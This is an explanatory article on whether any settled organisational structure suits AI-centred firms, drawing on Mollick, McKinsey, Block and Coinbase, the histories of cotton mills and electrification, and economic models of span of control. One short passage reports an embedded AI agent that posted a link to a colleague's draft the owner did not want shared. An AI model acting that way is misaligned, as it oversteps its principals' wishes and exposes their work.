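# Does Anyone Know the Right Organisational Structure for Firms Built Around AI?

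## The claim that no settled structure exists, and the terms needed to judge it

A firm's organisational structure is how it divides work, groups people into teams, and assigns decisions and reporting lines. Most larger firms use a hierarchy, in which staff report to managers, who report to more senior managers, and so on up to a chief executive. During 2026, as AI systems became able to work for hours without supervision, some companies began to rearrange that hierarchy. Some removed levels of management. Others merged jobs from separate departments, or let two or three people take on projects that used to occupy dozens. Consultants and chief executives have published accounts of how to do this, but some management researchers say that nobody knows yet.

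Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, said "There's no playbook" in Sana's 2026 podcast interview *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, and that anyone who claims to have one is lying. His reason is partly that systems able to take on a long task and finish it alone had been practical for only a few months when he spoke. Before that, people used AI by trading messages with a chatbot. In a March 2026 post quoted by the design agency Big Medium, he wrote that "we clearly don't have rules or role models" for AI at work.

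The other part of his argument does not depend on how new the technology is. AI does well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder, and Mollick points out that nobody at an AI company is working out which tasks it does well for, say, a supply chain manager at a German carmaker. Only people who know the job can find out, by trying. Firms have for decades bought their organisational ideas from consultants who sell one general approach to many clients. In *Making AI Work*, a 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he writes that this "won't work here, at least for a while".

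Mollick calls his practical advice "leadership, lab and crowd". Leaders set a direction and reward staff who reveal how they use AI. The crowd, meaning everyone else, gets the tools and discovers uses for them. The lab, a small group that works on little else, turns the best discoveries into tools for the whole firm. In a company of 50, the lab might be the chief executive for two days a week. This is a method of searching for a structure, and it doesn't specify which one a firm will find. Mollick has his own commercial interest in the subject. He published a book, *Co-Existence*, in October 2026, advertises it in his posts, and gives keynote talks to managers, and he loses nothing if the experiments he recommends go on for years.

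The consultancy McKinsey is more confident. For McKinsey's *The seven operating truths of AI-native companies*, its staff met leaders of 15 companies that had put AI at the centre of their work, from four-person start-ups to established global platforms. They boiled the conversations down to seven rules:

- treat AI as a teammate
- build only what makes the firm distinctive, and decide case by case what else to buy
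- make the knowledge in people's heads searchable
- keep AI models and tools interchangeable
- let AI systems earn their freedom step by step
- run the technical platform centrally, while business teams decide what to do with it
- spread the use of AI by example, sharing, measurement and hiring

McKinsey's best argument is that the firms converged. Its staff expected 15 different stories but heard much the same one from firms in crop breeding, finance and health care. If unconnected firms arrive at the same way of working, something about the technology probably favours it. That inference is reasonable, but these firms are less independent than it requires. They use much of the same software (Slack comes up repeatedly), and McKinsey picked them.

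The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem. McKinsey's *Emerging ideas for leaders* (2026), a June newsletter, presented the seven truths as what separates these companies "from the rest". But the article describes no firm that followed the rules and failed, and none that ignored them and did well. StrongDM, a small security software company that Mollick described to Sana, may be an example of the latter. It forbids people to write code or even to look at it. AI agents write the code, other agents attack it, and a person only decides whether to ship the result. This is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's rule about earning freedom step by step, though Mollick thinks StrongDM has gone too far.

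Most of the seven truths also have little to do with structure, because they concern software purchasing, record-keeping and habits. The advice to centralise the platform and leave the tasks to business teams is about who decides what. The advice on teammates and on autonomy is partly about structure, because it moves tasks and approvals between people and machines. McKinsey does not specify a number of management levels or a team size, and a firm could follow all seven while keeping most of its present organisation chart.

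The two sides' advice on what to do next is more similar than it sounds. McKinsey's central platform team is much like Mollick's lab, and its business teams are much like his crowd. They disagree about measurement, though. McKinsey tells firms to publish leaderboards of AI use by department, while Mollick calls the leaderboard Meta once kept, which ranked use by volume, obviously the wrong approach.

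McKinsey sells help with reorganisations, and it ties the seven truths to Rewired, its own playbook for reorganising. Elsewhere it says that "a new management playbook" is emerging, and its competitor Bain offers "seven deliberate strategic choices". Yet McKinsey's *The operating model advantage* says that operating models protect a company from its rivals because they "cannot simply be purchased or replicated overnight". If that is true, a reader cannot copy a structure from an article either.

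### A firm of 60 people

The executives who offer their own companies as a model make a more definite claim about structure, and understanding it requires a few terms. Suppose a firm that sells booking software to dental clinics has a chief executive, four department heads, eight team leads and 47 individual contributors, who do the work and manage nobody. The firm has four layers, or levels of the reporting hierarchy. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them, so the chief executive's span is four, each department head's is two, and each team lead's is five or six.

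Managers reduce the number of connections a firm needs to keep people informed. Sixty people form 1,770 possible pairs (60 × 59 ÷ 2), far too many for everyone to keep everyone else informed. A hierarchy replaces them with 59 reporting lines, but it also puts more people between one employee and another. How many depends on the span, which is the number of direct reports each manager has. If every manager has a span of *s*, a firm with *L* layers can hold at most 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*^(*L*−1) people. With a span of four, three layers hold 21 people and four hold 85, so a firm of 60 needs four layers. With a span of eight, three layers hold 73, so the same firm needs only three.

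Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, build their case on that trade-off. Jack Dorsey runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha advises Sequoia, the venture capital firm that published the essay. They say one leader can manage three to eight people, so large firms need many layers, and information moves through them slowly. They argue that AI can keep an up-to-date picture of the whole company and give each person the context that managers used to pass along, so the layers lose their purpose. Munis (2026), reporting for Fortune, took this to mean the complete extinction of middle management.

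Dorsey and Botha expect the pattern to "reshape how companies of all kinds operate". They also write that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break. They say the plan depends on an AI model of the company's own operations, which Block can build because its remote staff leave a record of everything they do, and on a rich stream of customer data, which Block gets from millions of payments. Plenty of firms have neither. Both men also stand to gain if investors believe the story.

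The idea still spread quickly. About five weeks after the essay, Fortune (2026) reported that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was rebuilding it as "an intelligence, with humans around the edge". He allowed at most five layers below his own position, and People Matters gives the new span as 15 or more direct reports per leader. A commentary in Fortune (2026) asked whether other firms should follow Coinbase and Meta, and answered "not necessarily". Coinbase could not have seen any results from the idea before adopting it, so the speed of imitation is not evidence that it works.

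Suppose the dental software firm did something similar and turned its eight team leads back into individual contributors. It would be flatter, with three layers instead of four and 13 or 14 direct reports for each department head, but it would still employ 60 people. It could instead dismiss a dozen individual contributors and keep all four layers. Announcements tend to present job cuts and structural changes together, but a firm can make either without the other.

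An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At the dental software firm, an agent might read a customer's complaint, find the fault in the code, write a repair, test it and pass it to an engineer for approval. If engineers get through more repairs as a result, productivity has risen but the firm's structure has not changed. If support staff start to approve small repairs themselves, the division of work between the two departments has changed, and somebody has to decide who is responsible for a faulty repair.

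Agents also need to be given a place in the reporting lines. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a study in which Google researchers put an agent with its own account on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent got a lot of work done, but it also took minor problems to senior people and posted a link to a draft that the draft's owner did not want anyone to see yet.

The last term, general-purpose technology, means one that most of the economy uses and that brings its full benefits only after firms change how they work, as with electricity. This is why people expect structure to matter so much for AI. Mollick applied the term to AI in UNLEASH's *If you're not delegating work to AI, you’re not experimenting hard enough* (2026). McKinsey agrees, and The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* quotes its view that such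 technologies "rarely create value in a single wave". Both think that firms must reorganise, but Mollick is more sceptical that anyone can yet tell them which structure to adopt.

### Three claims that sound like one

"Nobody knows the right structure" can mean several things. The most modest version is that nobody has a template today, meaning a structure known well enough that other firms can copy it and expect it to work. Refuting this takes one good case in which a group of firms adopts a structure somebody else worked out and does better than similar firms that kept their old one. One company's success with its own design, however large, doesn't refute the claim, because nobody has copied the design yet. A few failed reorganisations don't prove it, since firms can botch a sound plan.

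A stronger version of the claim is that no single template could fit all firms. To settle it, researchers would need to observe the same structure in different settings and see whether it helps some firms and harms others. Two sources hint that it would. In *Fragments*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) reports a warning from Laura Tacho, who collects data on how companies use AI. She says that "there is no typical experience with AI" and that it often amplifies a company's existing practices, good or bad. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives an older example of a flat organisation whose performance dropped once it had to turn new technology into a polished consumer drone.

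Firms may all face the same basic problems, but a shared problem can have different solutions. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, an INSEAD working paper, extends the idea of shared problems to groups of AI agents. It sorts the failures from 1,642 recorded runs of such groups almost perfectly into the standard problems of organising. Even if no template fits every firm, there may still be one for small software firms and another for banks, and a manager at either would want only the one for their own kind of firm.

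Another claim is that the best structure keeps changing because AI does. Mollick had written for a year that people would need to organise AI agents much as they build a company, deciding who does what. He withdrew this advice in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), after OpenAI set thousands of agents on a famous mathematical problem with very little direction and they produced a proof in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages. But his advice was about agents, and the example may not apply to the people in a firm. The same arrangement of people could remain best even if AI improved every month. To show that the best structure changes, someone would have to repeat the same comparison of structures with successive generations of AI and find that the ranking changes.

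Mollick has made all three claims at different times. His phrase "at least for a while" fits the claim that nobody has a template yet. When he writes that outsiders don't know a particular firm's industry or context, he is closer to saying that no template fits all firms. He also told UNLEASH that firms need to be able to keep changing, because AI is on an exponential curve. Which claim is true affects what a manager should do. A firm can wait for a missing template, which may turn up next year. But if the best structure keeps changing, waiting won't help, and the firm should make its own structure easy to change.

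### Which evidence deserves most weight

Randomised experiments come first. They assign the new arrangement by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the arrangement. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports one on AI and teamwork. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Experimenters can easily give AI to half of a group of workers but can hardly impose a new hierarchy on half of a group of firms, so most experiments provide more evidence about AI's effect on output than about structure. A trial with 515 start-ups comes closer to the question of structure because it concerns the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process.

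Comparisons between firms are weaker evidence than experiments, because firms choose their own structures. In a survey that McKinsey cites, companies that credited AI with at least 5% of their operating profit were three times more likely than others to pursue a broad redesign. Redesign may have raised profits, or firms that were already doing well may have had the money and confidence to attempt it. The companies also estimated the share of profit due to AI themselves.

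Comparing a single firm before and after a change gives even weaker evidence. McKinsey's example is Toyota, which replaced dozens of planning spreadsheets with an AI system and shrank the planning team by more than 80%, moving people to other work. We can't observe what would have happened if Toyota had kept the spreadsheets. Economists also describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls after a firm adopts a technology and rises later, so a structure may look like a failure after six months even if it would have raised productivity within three years.

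Surveys show how common a practice is and what people believe about it. McKinsey found that only 21% of companies had fundamentally redesigned their operating models around AI, but this doesn't show whether those companies were right to do so. Staff also conceal some of their AI use. In 2025, One Useful Thing estimated that at most about 20% of workers used official company chatbots, while more than 40% admitted to using AI at work.

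Executives' statements come last. They are a good source for what a firm intends, how many layers it plans to keep and when it made the change, but a poor one for results, because the speaker chose the structure and usually has shareholders to reassure. Executives may also not know how their employees work. In McKinsey's research, the share of workers who reported that AI helps with 30% or more of their daily tasks was three times what leaders expected.

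Studies based on interviews share much of this weakness. Wharton Generative AI Labs (2026) used 20 structured interviews and found the most dramatic results at game studios built around AI from the start. Asking 20 studios similar questions gives better evidence than one chief executive's post, but the studios were still reporting on themselves.

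## How firms reorganised after mechanisation, electricity, computers and early industrial AI

Firms have had to organise around new technology without a template before. The owners of the first cotton mills had machines that clearly worked but no settled idea of how to arrange a factory around them, and manufacturers were in a similar position with electric motors a century later. Both groups eventually found an arrangement that lasted, so historians can measure how long it took and see who worked it out. The evidence on computers is patchier. The data on AI in factories are much better, but they end just before ChatGPT's release.

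### Cotton mills in France

Before mechanisation, women spun most cotton yarn at home, one thread at a time. Merchants brought them raw cotton and collected the yarn. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors built machines that spun many threads at once, and the earliest roughly tripled a worker's output. The machines were expensive and usually ran on water power, so owners had to move the work into factories.

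This changed almost everything about how the work was organised. An owner had to place the machines so that cotton moved smoothly from one to the next, carry power to every floor, and split the job into much narrower tasks. Pay was a problem too. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill the speed of the whole line determined what any one person produced. Some owners paid teams, and others hired entire families. It took British mills until around 1830 to settle on paying more than the going rate, so that workers had something to lose.

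Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used French government surveys to study how mill owners learned all this. Officials recorded 340 mechanised mills in 1806 and 528 in a census around 1840. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile earned 8.7 times as much revenue per worker as a mill at the 10th, but by 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Average productivity rose by 82% between the two surveys. It grew by 3.9% a year at the 10th percentile and by only 1.0% at the 90th, so most of the gain came from the disappearance of unproductive mills.

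They attribute the wide early spread to the way the parts of a mill depend on each other, so that one bad decision reduces the benefit of several good ones. Suppose output depends on layout, power, the strength of the building and the management of labour, and that the four effects multiply. An owner who gets each one 90% right reaches about 66% of the best possible output (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the layout is only 30% right, output drops to about 22%. Early owners had nobody to copy, so many got at least one thing badly wrong.

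The mill buildings show that early owners were guessing at the right design. Historical records give the dimensions of 58 mills with a known founding date, half of them from before 1820. The early mills had up to seven floors, and their shapes ranged from long and thin to square. Later owners mostly built about three floors and made the mill twice as long as it was wide. Tall mills were a fire hazard, and a longer building suited the machines better. Owners also learned from their neighbours, often by hiring the engineers who had built a mill nearby. In 1806, mills far from a top performer were much less productive than mills close to one. By 1840, the difference in productivity associated with distance was less than a fifth as large.

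In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years produced 58% more per worker than older mills. This counts against the idea that all of this was just people learning to operate the machines, since staff at the older mills had more practice. The gap barely changed after the economists allowed for newer machinery, but it had gone by 1840, when only about 5% of the 1806 mills survived. The most likely reason for the gap is that later mills could copy a better design, while early owners were left with the buildings they had already put up.

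The most useful part of the study is its comparison of cotton with metallurgy and paper milling, which adopted new British technology in the same decades. Ironworks switched from charcoal to coal, and paper mills installed a machine that formed the paper. But both industries had run plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into their existing buildings. Productivity rose by 68% in metallurgy and 33% in paper, and good and bad plants improved together. Far more plants also survived than in cotton (38% in metallurgy and 12% in paper). New machinery alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the pattern in cotton.

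The industries being compared also differed in other ways, and French officials surveyed them in different years, during a revolution and a long war. The pattern held when the economists checked for the effects of battles, trade blockades and regional differences. The building records are weaker evidence, because large mills were more likely than small ones to leave them.

By about 1830, according to a historian whom Juhász and colleagues quote, few British mill owners needed to be original in their internal layout. They had a template to follow, which had taken roughly half a century to appear. French owners departed from it by building fewer floors to reduce the risk of fire, which may have been practical only because water power let them stay in the countryside, where land was available. The early owners gained little from the template, since most had already gone out of business.

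### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A typical factory of the 1870s had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned a metal shaft that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion from that shaft to shorter ones and then down to the machines. Workers had to place their machines in rows parallel to the shaft. The shafts and belts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the entire factory. Owners built their factories with many floors around the central engine, according to History News Network's summary of the economic historian Paul David's work.

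*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers replaced this system in three steps. First, from about 1883, they used an electric motor to turn the same long shaft, leaving the inside of the factory unchanged. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the early 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a much shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A firm could now run one department overtime without turning the shafts in all the others, and point each shaft whichever way suited the building. In 1897 a manufacturer in Connecticut built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main block, a layout that would have been very awkward with belts and a central engine.

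The last step was to put a motor on each machine and remove the shafts altogether. A few firms did this before 1900, but it became usual only in the 1920s. Without the shafts, managers could place machines in the order of the work, so a part moved from one operation to the next without crossing the building. With no belts overhead, they could also install cranes and better lighting.

Some of these changes were organisational in the strict sense. Firms regrouped people by bringing related operations that used to be far apart into a single specialised department. Machine operators no longer had to oil shafts and tighten belts, and they could stop their own machine or change its speed without affecting anyone else's. Devine doesn't discuss foremen, so the effect on supervision is partly guesswork. Presumably foremen could oversee a part's progress more easily when most of the steps happened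 in one room, but could rely less on the engine to set a common pace.

Firms were slow to reorganise around electric motors. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These figures overstate how quickly firms reorganised, because they include motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors that drove a single machine. A shoe factory in Maine was still using line shafts in 1962.

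Part of the delay was physical. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and were slow to redesign them. Most small firms couldn't buy electricity until utilities expanded after 1900, and few large firms wanted to scrap a working steam plant. Together, individual motors also needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one, because each had to handle its own machine's peak load. Firms putting up new buildings found the change much easier.

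Buyers had also misunderstood what they were buying. Salesmen promised savings on coal, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so even a large saving hardly mattered. Manufacturers who reorganised reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers, and an engineer at one motor company admitted that customers had discovered savings nobody had promised them. In 1905 Detroit's electricity company started lending motors to manufacturers and giving them free engineering help. Manufacturers compared results at meetings of engineering societies, where people debated the merits of group and individual motors for years. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to say which system was better without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions.

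Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards, which fits the spread of individual motors but also other changes of the 1920s. The reports of 20% to 30% gains came from enthusiastic adopters, some of whom sold electrical equipment, and nobody compared their factories with similar ones that kept their shafts. Devine's history describes well what firms did and why they thought it worked, but it gives less evidence than the French data of how much of the gain came from reorganising.

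He also gives an example of a major technology that needed little reorganisation. When American factories moved from water wheels to steam engines earlier in the nineteenth century, they kept their shafts, belts and general layout. They chose steam mainly for its direct cost and its availability in more places and seasons.

### Computers

Paul David made electrification famous among economists by comparing it with computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David responded in a 1990 article that an observer in 1900, two decades after the light bulb, would have seen few signs of an electrical revolution. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter post, recalls that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the time.

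According to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, total factor productivity in the United States, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Some economists blamed poor measurement for the slowdown, and others thought that people had oversold computers. David thought the gains were real but would take decades, because firms needed new skills and new forms of organisation and would waste money on some that failed.

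The economist Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation. He calculated that computers and software were too small a share of the economy to add more than about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth. David accepted that this might be right, but replied that it couldn't explain why productivity growth had collapsed. We can't learn much about organisational structure from either argument, because national statistics don't identify which firms reorganised.

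Economists studied individual firms to test whether changes in technology and organisation were complements, meaning that each is worth more when a firm also makes the other. For example, a computer system that shows warehouse staff what customers have ordered is worth more if those staff are allowed to decide what to ship. Researchers can check whether firms tend to adopt both changes together, and whether firms with both do better than firms with only one. The best-known study of this kind is by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002). McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, cite it as evidence that a firm's organisation shapes what it gains from technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitt also suggested that the productivity surge of the 1990s was partly a delayed return on years of reorganisation.

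As with other comparisons between firms, good management could explain both the computers and the organisation. But this approach does allow for different firms needing different arrangements. Later work found that predictive analytics, software that forecasts things such as demand from past data, paid off in factories that made a few products in large volumes, while those with a wide mix of products didn't see the same benefit. Industries that invested heavily in computers also developed a wider gap between their best and worst firms, as cotton spinning had, though this could have other causes.

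### AI in American factories before ChatGPT

The dip that David expected, the first part of the productivity J-curve, can have two causes. One is an accounting problem, which a firm can ignore. If staff spend a year redesigning a process, their wages count as a cost straight away but the new process doesn't count as output, so productivity seems lower than it is. The other is real disruption that the firm has to survive, such as stopped production lines, backup systems and skills that no longer apply.

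McElheran and colleagues found signs of disruption. Working with the US Census Bureau, they studied two datasets. One covered about 55,000 manufacturing firms, with AI use in 2017 and performance from 2012 onwards. The other covered about 28,500 individual plants in 2021. The AI was software that learns from its surroundings and then predicts, recommends or decides, such as a camera system that spots faulty parts or a program that schedules maintenance. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021, usually for a small share of their work. The data predate the generative AI tools that arrived from late 2022.

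Plants that use more AI produce more in the raw data. But after allowing for size, industry, equipment and management, plants with one standard deviation more AI use were 1.3% less productive. Among firms tracked from 2012 to 2017, those that took up more AI lost about 2% of their productivity.

The economists also estimated a far larger loss of 44%, but the 1% to 2% figures are a better guide to an ordinary adopter. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so users and non-users may differ in hidden ways. To account for this, the economists used a survey question about what held AI back. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used more AI, and the economists argue that such expertise has little to do with how well a plant runs otherwise. If that is true, the answers work a little like a lottery for AI use. The 44% estimate applies only to plants that this expertise tipped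 into adopting, about 3% of the sample, which were typically less digitised than average and away from headquarters. Its margin of error is also large, running from roughly 13% to 65%. And since only about 12% of managers named expertise as a barrier, the others include many who may never have considered AI seriously.

The evidence of disruption comes from the same method. Plants that adopted AI cut staff, bought more robots and held more half-finished goods, which manufacturers normally try to keep low. An accounting problem could make a plant look unproductive, but it wouldn't leave the plant with more unfinished goods.

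The firms that survived recovered later. Those with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 grew their workforce by an extra 0.8% by 2021, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. Their revenue and output per worker also grew slightly faster. The economists couldn't date the turning point, and they warn that these later gains may be overstated because firms that failed dropped out of the data.

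The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that AI raised productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it in older ones. The average firm was 25 years old. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also lost less productivity, but competing on cost did not reduce the loss.

Established factories often rely on routines that collect knowledge from ordinary workers. At one car plant, workers noted problems on whiteboards, and engineers used the notes to fix the line for everybody. Older plants probably fared worse with AI because they dropped many such routines when they adopted it, while young plants had fewer to lose. At the older plants, fewer people outside management reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The economists estimate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of the older plants' losses, though they had to take the value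 of such practices from other research, including an experiment in Indian factories.

So the older plants changed who received information and who could act on it, apparently without meaning to. An owner who looked only at the organisation chart might have missed this. Large companies may have seen some benefit alongside the damage, however. By one estimate, plants that didn't use AI themselves had about 40% higher output per worker if other plants in the same firm did. That estimate uses the same survey question and shares its weaknesses.

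McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that good past performance didn't predict which plants would adopt AI. They suspect that a lack of readiness to reorganise was one of the main obstacles. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", particularly for established firms.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some new technologies have led firms to reorganise, while others have fitted into existing structures. People who want firms to reorganise around AI usually cite electricity, an example of the first kind. They rarely cite the change from water to steam, or the French paper mills that installed a new machine and carried on much as before. A firm can't tell from history alone which kind AI will be for it. A bank that uses AI to draft letters may need no new structure, but a software company where agents write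 most of the code might, because checking the code becomes a bigger job than writing it.

These studies cover buildings, departments, pay and access to information. None of them counts management layers or measures spans of control either, so citing electrification as a reason to remove middle managers goes beyond the evidence they provide.

Newcomers adapted more easily both in the cotton mills and, two centuries later, in American factories that adopted AI. Devine's account of new buildings points the same way. This finding seems the most likely to carry over, so start-ups may have a similar advantage today. The reason for it could be weaker now, because a company can redraw its reporting lines quickly, whereas a mill owner couldn't make a finished building narrower. But quick reorganisation has its own risk. In the American plants, older staff and routines held knowledge that no organisation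 chart recorded, and a firm that removes people quickly could lose that kind of knowledge.

AI has spread faster than electric motors did. Less than three years after ChatGPT's release, One Useful Thing estimated that more than 40% of workers used AI at work, while motors took about a quarter of a century to supply 25% of factory power. Firms can rent AI over the internet, so they don't have to wait for power stations or new machine tools. But a firm can use a technology long before it reorganises around it, as factories did when they kept their line shafts after adopting electric motors. McKinsey's finding that 21% of companies had redesigned their operating models suggests that this is happening again with AI.

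AI might also help with the redesign itself, which no spinning machine or motor could do. An AI system can read a company's messages and records, find out who waits for whom, and suggest a different division of work. This could save a lot of the effort that mill owners spent on trial and error, though it would help less with testing a new structure than with proposing one. Mill owners learned that a layout was bad when the mill lost money, and a firm that tries an AI's suggestion still has to wait to see how it affects customers, staff turnover and accounts. None of the four episodes provides evidence on how much time this help would save.

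The most important difference may be how fast the technology changes. For French mill owners, more than 30 years passed before a completely new type of spinning machine spread widely in the 1840s. That gave them time to find out which designs worked and to copy them from one another. AI agents went from a novelty to doing long tasks alone within a couple of years. If firms need five years to find out which structure suits a technology, and the technology is very different after two, they could keep learning without ever arriving at a template.

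## Why economic models disagree about managers and layers

Since 2023, economists have published several models that try to predict which structure suits AI. A correct prediction could let firms skip some of that trial and error, but the models disagree about whether managers will have more or fewer direct reports and whether whole layers will disappear. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, some of which a firm can check against its own records.

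### Managers as people who answer hard questions

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed that firms have hierarchies to reduce how much people have to learn. In his model, work consists of solving problems, some common and some rare. Training everybody to solve all of them would be wasteful, because most people would hardly ever use the rarer knowledge. So workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to experts. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this management by exception in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (2014), a survey of the research that followed. Training workers in the rare problems and experts in the common ones would cost the same, but the workers would then need help far more often.

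The experts' time limits how many workers each of them can support:

span of control = 1 ÷ (problems per worker × share passed up × expert time per problem)

In symbols, *s* = 1 / (*p* × *q* × *t*), where *p* is the number of problems each worker faces in a day, *q* is the share they can't solve, and *t* is the fraction of an expert's day that each unsolved problem takes. Garicano fixed *p* at one, but AI can change how much each worker takes on, so it helps to let *p* vary.

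An invented insurance office receives 50 claims a day. Each worker handles one claim a day and passes half of their claims to an expert, who spends 0.2 days on each. The span, or number of workers per expert, is 1 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10, so the office needs 50 workers and five experts. If AI lets workers settle 80% of claims themselves, the span rises to 1 ÷ (1 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 25, and two experts are enough. If AI instead triples the number of claims each worker handles, and 40% of them still need an expert, the span falls to 1 ÷ (3 × 0.4 × 0.2), or about 4.

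AI has raised productivity in both cases, but the span has moved in opposite directions. In the case where it narrowed, the office now needs 17 workers and four experts to handle 50 claims a day. It employs fewer people at both levels than before, but has more experts per worker.

The three terms in the formula also affect one another, because a firm can change who it hires. If AI helps experts answer faster, the firm may save money by hiring less knowledgeable workers, who then ask more questions.

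There is some evidence that real firms work like this. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite research that found more knowledgeable partners in American law firms lead larger teams, as the theory predicts. But law firms are close to an ideal case for the theory. The "expert" in these models answers hard questions, and may not be the person who hires staff, settles their disputes or approves their holidays. Dorsey and Botha's plan for Block instead treats managers mainly as people who carry information.

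### Why the span might narrow before it widens

Generative AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such mistakes to Garicano's model. It assumes they are costly enough for a firm to have people check the AI's work, and compares four ways of using AI in a firm with one layer of workers and one of experts.

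| What the AI does | Knowledge the firm wants in new workers | Predicted span |
|---|---|---|
| Does the workers' easier tasks | More | Narrows, then widens; the expert layer may disappear |
| Helps workers with harder problems | Less | Narrows, then widens; the expert layer remains |
| Answers workers' questions in place of experts | Less | Drops on adoption, then widens |
| Helps experts answer faster | Less | Narrows, then widens |

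The first kind resembles a coding agent. The AI does the easiest tasks, and workers check all of its output, redo whatever is wrong and handle the harder tasks. Workers never needed the experts' help with the easy tasks, so at first roughly as many hard problems reach the experts as before. But the firm needs fewer workers, so it has fewer per expert.

Later the firm raises its hiring standard, because requiring each worker to know more costs less when there are fewer workers on the payroll. Workers also have to know enough to check the AI, so the minimum standard rises as the AI takes on harder tasks. More knowledgeable workers pass fewer problems up to experts, and eventually the firm cuts experts faster than workers, which widens the span (the number of workers per expert).

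This first dip can be too small for a real firm to notice. With the costs from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations and an error rate of 10%, their formulas give a span of about 3.4 before AI. The span falls by about 4%, to 3.25, when the AI does a little over a third of the tasks, and reaches 5.8 when it does 80%.

In the paper's formulas, the dip also depends on how much workers could do before AI arrived, although the text presents it as common to all four uses. When AI does the workers' tasks, the span dips only if workers used to solve less than half of all problems on their own. When AI helps workers or experts, it dips only if workers used to solve more than half. In other cases the span widens from the start. The cut-off of one half comes from assuming that problems are spread evenly from easy to hard.

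The paper's main advice is that firms shouldn't remove senior staff early, because they may need as many as before, or more, for some time. That fits a firm whose workers already solve most problems and now have an AI assistant. It hires less knowledgeable people, who ask more questions, so it needs more experts for a while. The advice is less convincing for a firm where AI does the tasks itself. In the model, such a firm needs slightly fewer experts from the beginning, and the span of control narrows only because the number of workers falls faster.

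Two layers collapse into one only when AI does the workers' tasks and is both capable and reliable. In the formulas, the threshold depends on the share of problems that workers could originally solve. If that share was 65%, the expert layer disappears once the firm needs only 65% as much worker time, including checking, to produce the same output. Everyone left then knows as much as an expert and is paid like one, so this differs greatly from removing the managers and keeping the same staff.

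Firms keep the expert layer when AI helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge, because the workers can't tell whether its answers are right and someone more senior has to check them.

All of this assumes that people check the AI's work. Xu and colleagues say their predictions are sharpest in fields such as software, law and finance, where an answer is clearly right or wrong and mistakes are expensive. Even in software, the model doesn't cover firms such as StrongDM, where AI agents, not people, check the code.

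### AI that asks for help when it is stuck

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, also build on Garicano, but the AI in their model makes no hidden mistakes. In their main case, an AI agent works like a person with a fixed amount of knowledge, solving the problems it can and passing the rest to an expert. Nobody has to check its finished work, so an expert's span depends only on how often the agents ask for help.

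In one of their illustrations, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and each question takes up half of an expert's available time. Before AI, the most knowledgeable expert has a span of about 8.5 and supervises the best workers, who solve about 76% of problems alone. When AI agents that can solve 42.5% of problems arrive, people who know more than the agents stop doing routine work under an expert. The top expert then supervises agents that need help more often than the old staff did, and the span falls to about 3.5. If the agents can solve 85% of problems, the span instead rises to about 13.

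The effect varies among experts. Those who used to supervise the least knowledgeable workers get wider spans even with the weaker AI, so a firm's average span could stay the same while individual teams change a lot. These spans count AI agents as well as people. A manager with a span of 13 might have no human reports, and an ordinary organisation chart would not show this.

Ide and Talamàs limit firms to two layers for simplicity, so their main results can't show how many layers a firm should have. They also describe a whole economy after wages have adjusted and people have finished moving between jobs. A single firm with its present staff may take years to reach that point.

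In a version of the model where AI can only give advice, nobody supervises AI workers, and the least knowledgeable people benefit most because they can take their questions to the AI instead of a human expert. The economy produces less than it would with AI agents that do the work themselves.

### Models in which the hierarchy never gets deeper

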